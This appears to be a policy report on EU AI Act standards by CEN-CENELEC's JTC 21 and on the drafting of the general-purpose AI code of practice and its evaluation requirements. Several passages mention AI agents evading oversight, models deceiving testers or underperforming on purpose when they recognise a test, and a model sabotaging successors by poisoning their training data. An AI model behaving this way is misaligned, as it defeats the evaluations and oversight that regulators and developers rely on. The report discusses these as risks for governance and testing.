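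CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite, applicable in any sector. Nannini and colleagues use the enquiry draft to explain how the parts connect. A provider has to list every legal requirement that applies to each of its systems and choose a way to meet each one, such as a harmonised standard. It also has to monitor its systems after sale, report serious incidents and keep its documentation up to date. A maker of medical devices can build all this into its existing quality system.

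EN 18286 requires a company to choose methods, most of which JTC 21 has not finished writing. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, so a company that follows it fully still has to show in some other way that, for example, its training data are good enough.

### Shortcuts for six late drafts

JTC 21 missed the first request's deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2025 as the extended deadline in the amended request, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a JTC 21 presentation that member states received, gives August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.

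The presentation attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. Nannini and colleagues put the number of contributors at more than 1,000 across the working groups and national bodies. The secretariat first tried shortening administrative processing times and adding resources.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC went further. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts who were already active on the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* names neither the experts nor their employers. The measures changed two stages of the procedure:

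- **Drafting.** The small group completes the text, and the working group then receives it "for information and final comments". Normally the working group would develop the text itself.
- **Voting.** If the public enquiry has a positive result, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish the standard. JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it begins to prepare immediately after publication.

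CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. They say that they consulted the four organisations with guaranteed access and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But the second change makes commenting much less useful. If the age-group test had become a "should" in the small group's draft, a consumer organisation could still point this out, but a positive vote would put the weaker wording in the first edition. The Commission could then cite that edition, and companies could rely on it until a new one replaced it.

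The shortcuts also make the Commission's assessment more important, because fewer people can correct a draft before the Commission assesses it. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission planned to assess drafts before the public enquiry as well, which would let it ask for changes while the committee can still make them.

### Where the standards stand

The boards hoped to have the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to European Parliament Research, all the main standards except EN 18286 were still in development on 21 October 2026.

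| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development; the committee had over 400 requests for reconsideration to review in spring 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development; significant parts were unfinished in early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
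| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment framework | How companies and inspectors check compliance | 43 | In development |

EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after the end of 2026 would miss 2 December 2027, when the first postponed duties on high-risk systems apply. Skipping the formal vote should save some time, but companies also need time to apply a finished standard.

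The Commission said in February 2026 that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It was not planning common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### What the request leaves out

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission says the amended request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. This list omits Article 9, on risk management, although that is one of the ten subjects in the original request and JTC 21 is writing a standard for it. The other nine subjects are data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

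All of these duties apply to high-risk systems, whether or not Article 9 is included, so the request gives JTC 21 no mandate to require the dangerous-capability evaluations that Article 55 leaves undefined.

Misalignment is closer to the committee's subjects, because Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for this article must address AI agents that evade oversight. A model may have learned this behaviour from examples in its training data, or developers may have accidentally rewarded it during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. In either case, telling the model not to evade oversight may not work.

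Their remedy, however, is to place external limits on what the agent can do. For example, an agent that summarises emails could read the inbox but would have no technical means of sending or deleting messages. This is a sensible precaution that works whatever the model tends to do, so a company could comply without running a misalignment evaluation to measure those tendencies.

Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 drafts, but confidentiality rules let them cite clauses only from the quality management standard. They mostly inferred the content of the others from the Act. The risk management standard will have to take a system's autonomy into account, and the robustness standard covers resistance to adversarial attack, so one of them could still include a test of misaligned behaviour in a particular product. No published requirement in these standards includes such a test, and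 the only finished standard covers how a company manages its work.

The Commission had not issued a request for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. It refers providers to the code of practice instead.

### A second drafting track

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, want the Commission to take over part of the drafting. They propose a "twin track" in a report, which the University of Birmingham summarises in *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The standards bodies would keep standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over common specifications for subjects where a provider's interests conflict with other people's,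 or where the need to protect those people is politically contested. Yeung and Shaw place JTC 21's standards for high-risk systems on the Commission's track.

Their main argument is that such standards settle questions of value, and that well-resourced companies can influence the answers in a process with too little public scrutiny. One such question of value is how much worse recruitment software should be allowed to perform for older applicants.

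The standards bodies reply that consensus among many interests produces better standards and that inclusiveness has been a defining feature of JTC 21's work. The Commission also values the committee's knowledge of the state of the art. That knowledge is a strong argument for leaving test methods to the committee. The Commission's officials managed to review the drafts, but writing them would be far more demanding.

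The case for consensus has weakened since October 2025, at least for the six late drafts. A small group finishes those texts, and objections from the enquiry may have to wait for the next edition. The realistic alternative to a small group in the Commission is now sometimes a small group in JTC 21 whose members the public cannot identify. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the Commission can protect the Act's purpose without writing the standards itself. It rejected an unsuitable definition of risk, and JTC 21 wrote another text. This worked because the Commission had a specific definition to reject, and rejection is less useful when a draft lacks a requirement that nobody on the committee wanted to propose.

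The twin track would be difficult to operate too, because many of the standards mix technical questions with questions of value, and Yeung and Shaw leave the criteria for sorting them to further study. One option is to divide the work within a standard, so that the committee specifies how to measure bias and the Commission decides how much is acceptable. Companies would still lobby the Commission, but the Commission has to answer to Parliament and the courts. Hennessy and Mügge warn that too much intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

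Yeung and Shaw saw the missed deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to step in. But Article 41 allows this only if no suitable standard is expected soon, and JTC 21 has continued to promise standards. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform standardisation would clarify when it can use common specifications, but The Brussels Times describes them as a back-up for when full standards are not ready. Parliament and Council would have to go further than the Commission has proposed to make common specifications the first choice for contested subjects.

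## Who wrote the EU code of practice for the most capable models?

Nine outside experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice. They are easy to identify, unlike the people who write JTC 21's standards, because *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists all nine on its title page. Four more experts wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright. About a thousand people could comment on the drafts, but model providers also met the experts in separate workshops, and most of the controversy about who really shaped the code concerns those meetings.

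### How the AI Office chose the authors

The idea of putting independent people in charge came from an earlier EU code, on disinformation. Many auditors thought its first version, from 2018, was weak. The Commission then pressed the participants to bring in civil society and appoint an independent academic as chair. According to *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024), the AI Office used this experience as a blueprint. Kai Zenner worked on the AI Act as an adviser to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the firm Considerati.

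The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) asked academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The Office accepted applications between 30 July and 25 August 2024 and said it would judge applicants on their expertise, independence and ability to do the job. Besides running meetings, the chairs, whom Zenner and Kutterer called "de facto pen holders", had to write the code and revise it after each round of comments.

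A week before the work began, Voss and two other members of the European Parliament, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, reported that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. The three still had no answer when the plenary of all participants first met on 30 September (Euronews, 2024).

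The European Commission (2024) announced the appointments that day. It said it had given priority to expertise and independence, and had aimed for geographical diversity and gender balance. It published a biography of each expert, so outsiders could assess the people appointed. But it did not say how many people had applied or how the AI Office had compared them, so outsiders could not tell whether the office had passed over better candidates.

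These are the nine who wrote the Safety and Security chapter, with their backgrounds when they were appointed:

| Author | Role | Background | Closest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna, working on AI for science and medicine and on making it safe and reliable | Technical safety research |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Postdoctoral researcher at Oxford on standards for the most advanced AI; earlier work on algorithmic bias | Governance |
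| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Independent systems designer who helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's team for evaluating autonomous systems; formerly at DeepMind | Evaluation |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the AI institute Mila; shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning | Technical safety research |
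| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Founder of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin; lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety | Governance |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | PhD candidate in AI at Cambridge; co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute as a government adviser | Governance |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, company governance | Fellow at Stanford; member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 | Politics |
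| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, company governance | Researcher on AI regulation and the governance of computing power; earlier on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office | Governance |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, company governance | PhD candidate in computer science at Stanford, working on technical AI governance | Governance |

The last column is a judgment, and several people could be classified differently. Bengio's official biography covers deep learning in general and does not mention safety research. Rajkumar and Reuel are in the governance group because they had become known for governance work, but both were also doing doctorates in technical subjects. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) credits Samwald with good work on evaluations, which would move him from the first field to the second. Siméon Campos runs SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risk,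 and he considers the code a major success.

More of the nine came from AI governance than from any other field, however one classifies them. Six held university positions. Two had helped set up the UK's institute for testing advanced models, so the group had some direct experience of how a government runs evaluations. None of the biographies mentions legal training, although the chapter specifies legal duties, and none lists a current job with a model provider.

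Two of the other four authors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, were law professors who led the work on copyright. Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher who directs the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, chaired the work on transparency. Her vice-chair was Rishi Bommasani, who studied the societal impact of AI models at Stanford.

Some opponents of the code saw the appointments as a victory for campaigners. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". The description fits Privitera, who ran a non-profit, but most of the appointees worked at universities.

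The vice-chairs were less well known than the chairs, but they may have done much of the work on the code. Zenner later attributed a large part of the code's adoption to their practical expertise and the "countless hours" they put in (*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). Campaigners who concentrated on the views of chairs such as Bengio and Schaake may therefore have focused on the wrong people.

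### How everyone else took part

The plenary was open to model providers, other companies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts. Organisations had to be on the EU's Transparency Register, and providers had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. Participants then joined whichever of the four working groups they wanted.

The first group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered what became the Safety and Security chapter: how companies identify and assess risks, how they reduce them by technical means, and how they organise this work internally. The AI Office also had a role in the content. Under the call, the second group had to base its list of systemic risks on a proposal from the Office.

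The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. After each draft, the groups met online and participants sent in written comments. The experts also presented their work to representatives of the member states and a group of members of the European Parliament.

Sometimes the schedule made the meetings less useful. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) set 15 January 2025 as the deadline for written comments on that draft. The group on risk assessment met that same day and the group on company governance met a day later, so participants had little or no time to use what they learned there in their comments. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the providers' workshops took place the following week, so providers could discuss the draft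 with the people writing it after everyone else's deadline had passed.

The Commission and the AI Office have published several totals for participation. They look inconsistent because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Almost 430 | Submissions to an open consultation before drafting began |
| Nearly 1,000 | Participants in the first plenary, in September 2024 |
| 354 | Written responses to the first draft |
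| Over 1,400 | Stakeholders involved during the whole process |
| Over 1,600 | Written responses to all three drafts |

The first total does not measure plenary membership, because anyone with an interest could answer the consultation without joining the plenary. The second is closer to a count of people than of organisations. In December 2024 the Commission still put the figure at around 1,000, which it said included national officials and observers.

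The last two totals come from the AI Office's farewell message to participants, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces. The European Commission's press release from the same day, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), gave the number of stakeholders as "over 1,000". Both can be true, most likely because the larger figure is cumulative and includes people who joined late or took part only briefly, but the AI Office did not explain how it counted.

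The 1,600 responses include the 354 on the first draft, which leaves about 1,250 for the other two. For the later drafts, the AI Office used a general form and separate forms for working groups. One organisation could therefore send several responses to the same draft, so the higher count does not mean that interest grew. The totals do not show how many responses came from industry or how many changed the text.

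### Workshops for providers only

The AI Office also invited model providers to workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, on the grounds that providers were the main "addressees" of the code. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would ask questions based on the companies' consultation responses. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The official timeline shows four rounds of workshops, while Campos mentions more than ten workshops, which is possible if a round included several sessions.

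Corporate Europe Observatory, which had published an investigation of JTC 21 in January 2025, worked with the German campaign group LobbyControl to investigate the workshops. It published their findings in April 2025 as *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. The two groups obtained the reported list of companies the AI Office had invited. Fifteen of them, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included European developers such as France's Mistral AI and Finland's Silo AI. An invitation does not prove that a company attended every session.

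The investigation found that the other participants, from about 350 organisations, had much less contact with the code's authors. They had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online platform where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. There was no chat, and participants could not unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said they could respond to speakers only with emojis.

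The Commission gives a more favourable account, in which working group participants could give feedback orally, put questions to the chairs and answer polls. This is compatible with the investigation, which also mentions speaking slots, but people had to apply for a slot before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

Votes on questions also favour subjects that interest many participants. A question about how to elicit a model's hidden abilities might matter a lot for the Safety and Security chapter, but it would have trouble getting as many votes as one about copyright if most voters were rightsholders. In a workshop with thirty companies, a specialist could raise the point without needing votes.

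Finding allies was difficult too. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked people up afterwards. Her organisation criticised the process publicly in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) supports her on the timing, since it lists the chairs' plan to invite civil society to additional workshops as a next step.

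The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with the whole plenary, but the investigation's sources said it had not done so. In December 2024, two months after the first workshop, the Commission still wrote that the minutes "will be shared". Failing to share them is arguably more serious than holding the workshops. Companies may discuss their tests more frankly in a closed meeting, and the authors needed to know which requirements were workable. But without minutes, a critic could not answer a provider who had told the authors that some evaluation was impossible.

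Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of "structural favouring". Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes him as saying all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe the providers' workshops as additional to their place in the plenary.

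Google complained of the opposite in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Providers were indeed outnumbered. If fifteen companies were nearly half of the invited providers, there were a little over thirty, or about one in twelve of the participating organisations. But nobody voted on the code, so being outnumbered did them little harm. Access to the authors and enough staff to prepare detailed comments mattered more. Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

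The Commission has a better defence in Article 56 of the AI Act, which allows civil society to support the drafting but does not require it to take part. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could therefore be seen as a compromise, in which civil society got a place and providers got direct access. This defence shows that the workshops were lawful, but not why the other participants had to wait until the last round for a workshop or why they did not receive the minutes.

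More equal access would not have solved every problem. Some participants praised the process as inclusive but struggled to keep up with its speed and technical content, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Organisations with the right specialists were better able to keep up, even if they did not develop models. Campos names METR, which evaluates advanced models, and the research organisation RAND among those involved.

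### The consultants

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Earlier reporting had said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to such companies:

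- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office.
- Accenture, which sells generative AI services and calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members, at EUR 15,000 to 30,000 a year each. Members can give input on its research priorities.

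Whether these ties mattered depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants managed contacts with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the authors. Most of this is administrative, but summarising is a sensitive task when there are hundreds of comments. If a summary reduces a detailed proposal for external evaluation to "some respondents want more testing", the authors may never consider the proposal. The investigation does not show that any consultant distorted a summary.

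Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But he thought they could still be a problem from a democratic point of view, and that it was important to know whether the consultants had declared them. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports their argument that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. The tender had excluded organisations with conflicts of interest that could harm the work.

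### The final months

The plenary's final period for written comments ended on 30 March 2025. The drafters then worked on the final text in private. The Commission had planned to publish it in May, but it appeared on 10 July, so most participants went more than three months without seeing a new version.

Near the end of this period, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge than the ones about the workshops. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on European AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. They did not name the companies or say how they knew. Regnier's denial came two months earlier, so it does not address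 their charge.

If they were right, the late access mattered more than the workshops. In the autumn, other participants could still see the next draft and object to any change a company had obtained. By June there were no more rounds of comments, and a change would become final before the other participants knew about it.

Nemitz and Oueslati also suggested that companies could press for changes by threatening not to sign, because the code is voluntary and some people in the EU had come to judge its success by whether the big US companies signed. A civil society representative made a similar point to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that the drafters would not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". On this view, the providers' influence came less from the workshops than from their freedom not to sign. Reporters Without Borders did not have that leverage when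 it walked out, because it was not a potential signatory.

When the code came out, its nine authors described the text as the product of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They write that the text involved "difficult trade-offs" and difficult legal constraints, and they call it the best framework of its kind in the world. They do not say which trade-offs they made or for whom, and they do not discuss the late meetings.

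Much of the statement is instead about what the Commission should do next. It calls for regular updates, for example every two years, and an AI safety unit with 100 staff. It also criticises the AI Office for having nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Its authors were publicly criticising the body that appointed them, which is some evidence of their independence, at least from the Commission.

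They also wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They could not guarantee this, because the scope depends on the Act and the Commission. Such a narrow scope also means that about half or more of the companies invited to the workshops had no prospect of having to follow the chapter, although they had an interest in the chapters on transparency and copyright.

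### Appointed authors and a committee

If a company opposes a requirement for external evaluation in JTC 21, the working group has to look for wording that can win consensus. The code's authors could read the same objection, decide that it was weak and keep the requirement. This discretion helps explain how they finished in about ten months, while most of JTC 21's standards are still in development after more than three years. It also let specialists write detailed rules on evaluation without first persuading companies. But the AI Office chose the authors, which gave it more influence over the code than the Commission has over JTC 21. Civil society groups gained less than one might expect, because the authors could also delete a safeguard without their consent, and no national vote followed that might have restored it. The European Commission used appointed chairs again in October 2025, for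 a code on making AI-generated content transparent.

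## How did the code's evaluation requirements change between drafts?

The nine experts who wrote the Safety and Security chapter published three drafts before the final text. In the second and third drafts, they added notes explaining what they had changed, often naming the complaint that prompted a change. The final version has no such notes, so the reasons for the last changes are harder to establish.

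The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) gave most duties only a sentence or two and included open questions for participants, such as what makes an outside evaluator suitable. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) was much more detailed and included percentage targets. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the targets and described the methods at greater length. The final text, the Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025), condensed the March draft's 16 commitments into ten.

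### Four versions compared

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must assess | "Will treat" six as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | "Commit to treating" five as systemic; automated AI research becomes part of loss of control | "Shall select" four; discrimination leaves the list | The same four |
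| Loss of control and model propensities | Loss of control is on the list; propensities are "particularly relevant" sources of risk | "Loss of human oversight" is the new name; companies "commit to considering" propensities | The old name returns; evaluations have to cover "capabilities, propensities and effects" | Evaluations cover capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects |
| Rigour of evaluations | "Best-in-class", with "high scientific rigour" | Valid, reproducible and portable, with percentage targets | The standard of a major conference or leading journal, without percentage targets | Valid, reproducible and at least state of the art |
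| External evaluators | "Will ensure sufficient" independent testing before release | Needed if the company "cannot provide sufficient evidence" that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | "Shall ensure" external assessment "unless" the model is similar to, or derived from, a safe one | "Will ensure" external evaluation "unless" the model is similarly safe or the company finds no qualified evaluator |
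| Safety margins | None | "Considerable" | "Sufficiently wide", in numbers where possible | Appropriate to the risk and its uncertainties |
| Reports to the AI Office | "Ahead of the decisions they pertain to" | Due at release | "At the latest by the time" of release | Due at release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

Later drafts described the tests in more detail and added safety margins, but they also shortened the list of risks and delayed when the AI Office receives its information, so the requirements did not weaken steadily.

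### Testing how a model tends to behave

A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving users. All four versions mention propensities, but they differ in how clearly they require companies to test for them. In November, the measure on evaluations asked companies to assess a model's "capabilities and limitations", and only the general commitment on gathering evidence mentioned propensities. The December measure opened with the same duty, but added that each evaluation should take into account the capabilities, propensities or effects it provided evidence about. In March, the opening duty itself changed to cover "capabilities, propensities and effects", which gave misalignment evaluations a firmer basis.

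The code's description of loss of control also expanded between drafts. In November it was a single line about people being unable to control powerful autonomous models. By March it covered alignment with human intent, deception, evading oversight and a model's resistance to changes to its goals. The March draft gave an example of a level of risk that no model should reach: a model sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data.

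The final text lists capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as the tools a model can use) "and/or" effects. Read literally, "and/or" allows a company to test what its model can do without testing how it tends to behave. That reading would be hard to defend for loss of control, because the final description of this risk lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among its causes. It is easier to defend for the other three risks.

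### Percentage targets and other measures of quality

The December draft proposed numerical requirements that an official could check. In a company's report on a model, 75% of the evaluations would have to show high validity, meaning that the results are accurate in the test and also informative about the real world. Half of the evaluations for the most serious level of risk would have to be reproduced. Larger companies would have to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. For the most serious risks, engineering time spent drawing out a model's abilities would have to reach 75% of the time spent on the company's largest non-safety project.

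The authors had removed all of these targets by March. They explained that most were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without serving its purpose. For instance, it could raise its share of reproduced evaluations by dropping the ones that are hard to reproduce, which may also be the most informative. They added that counting engineering hours suited some companies badly and would not guarantee good tests. Some participants had also read the targets as compulsory, which the authors said they had not intended.

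The objections to the particular targets were sensible, but the March draft replaced the numbers with standards that depend on judgement. It required results sent to the AI Office to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or leading journal. The final text requires validity and reproducibility but sets no numerical target, so an official who doubts an evaluation has to argue about its quality.

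The drafts also differed on who decides what counts as state of the art. The December draft defined it as methods that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best. The March draft defined it as methods at the forefront of the field according to industry consensus or guidance from the AI Office, which gave companies a larger part in defining the standard they had to meet. The only explanation given for this change was that the definition now took industry consensus and official guidance into account. The final definition names none of these groups. It refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology, and requires more than the best practice that companies already accept.

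### Later reports to the AI Office

Under the November draft, a company would have had to send its safety report to the AI Office before deciding whether to release a model, and to use the same report for its own decision. Some respondents called the second requirement onerous and warned that it would harm internal decisions, for example because legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff began it. The December draft removed that requirement, and companies would instead include their reasoning in the report.

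The same draft moved the deadline to the time of release, so the AI Office may first see the test results when the public can already use the model. Providers had feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would in effect need official permission to release a model. The drafters took this complaint into account and pointed to the later deadline in their answer.

Under the March draft, a company also had to send the Office an assessment within four weeks of notifying it about a model with systemic risk. The assessment had to include forecasts of the model's capabilities, the risks the company had identified and its plans for dealing with them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked the drafters to delete this assessment, arguing that results from before the end of training would be premature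 and misleading. The final text has no separate assessment of this kind, but no published explanation links the deletion to the paper.

Companies lost some arguments about reporting. The first two drafts required companies to reassess their models at least every six months. The March draft dropped the fixed interval to avoid unnecessary work, but the final text again set a six-month interval, this time for updating the reports on a company's most capable models, with some exceptions.

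The changes reduced the public's access to information more than the AI Office's. Companies initially had to publish their frameworks and reports with sensitive passages removed. The March draft required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The final text keeps that limit and allows companies to publish just a summary. The drafters said they made the March change to bring the code closer to the AI Act.

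### What the final text requires before release

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is more capable than anything it has sold before. It starts with the four specified risks, which it cannot remove from its assessment:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it easier for a novice to build a weapon.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
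- Cyber offence, such as helping attackers disrupt critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, in which the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It decides for itself whether any of them is systemic. For each risk it selects, it describes scenarios in which the model could lead to harm.

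Next, the company collects information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as research papers, past incidents and interviews with experts, and then chooses its tests. These can include question sets, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much the model helps people. For the biological risk, the company might begin with exam questions about laboratory work, and it can stop there if the model fails them badly enough to rule out the risk conclusively. If the model does well, the company will need a more realistic test, such as a trial with novices.

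The testers then have to bring out the model's full ability, which is known as elicitation. A model might fail a task because it refuses to help, lacks a tool or has too little computing time. It might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose. Testers can use a version of the model without safeguards, give it tools or train it further on the task. They aim to match what a realistic attacker could do with the model and to reduce the chance that it deceives them. The company decides how much effort is enough, and the code sets no minimum number of hours.

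External evaluators must also test the model unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, with respect to a particular risk. The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the chapter appeared. The company must know the earlier model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm or score higher on relevant capability tests. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could meet these conditions, but a model that sets new records on biology tests would be very unlikely to meet them for biological risk.

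The second exemption applies if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for at least 20 business days, and found none. The company may then continue, but it must take the missing evaluation into account as a source of uncertainty. The company judges for itself whether either exemption applies, and it must explain its reasoning in the report to the AI Office.

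Finally, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm and compares the result, with a safety margin, to the risk tiers in its own framework. For example, if it has decided that a 50% success rate among novices is unacceptable, a measured rate of 47% should worry it, because better elicitation or a later update could easily add three percentage points. The company decides the size of the margin. The March draft called for a numerical margin where possible, but the final text only lists the uncertainties the company has to consider, such as under-elicitation and safeguards that might fail.

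If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must either reduce the risk and assess the model again or keep the model off the market. Otherwise it may proceed, but it must give the AI Office a report with its results, its reasons and any available reports from external evaluators. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office has received an interim version and considers that the company is acting in good faith.

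The company makes nearly every decision before release, and the AI Office reads its explanation and can ask questions. The four listed risks are the main exception, which is why companies and campaigners cared so much about the list.

### The dispute over discrimination

The first two drafts had large-scale illegal discrimination on the mandatory list. The December draft covered models whose own tendencies lead to discrimination, for instance when many organisations use them to make important decisions, and excluded intentional misuse and lawful free expression. It noted that a biased model could pass its patterns on to many products built with it.

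In the March draft, non-discrimination appeared only on a second list, alongside privacy, freedom of expression and the environment. A company had to consider the risks on this list but needed to assess one only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The final text did not restore discrimination to the mandatory list, though it still includes discriminatory bias among the propensities that can cause systemic risk.

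Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl drew on confidential lobby papers to investigate the drafting, and traced this change to industry. Google and Microsoft had both asked for it in identical words.

The matching words are good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. They are weaker evidence that the companies' request influenced the code's authors. The change followed the request, but the authors may have already decided to remove discrimination, or somebody else may have persuaded them. The authors received 336 responses to the December draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Without seeing those responses and the authors' internal discussions, nobody can tell how much the two companies' request mattered.

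In March, the authors said they had removed risks so that the list would focus on those specific to the most advanced models. They called some of the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and EU data protection law.

This reason has some support in the Act, which defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A simple program from ten years ago could discriminate against job applicants but could not help design a pathogen. But the definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights and harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". One biased model inside thousands of products fits that part of the definition well. The drafters had evidently accepted this argument in December and did not explain why they no longer found it convincing.

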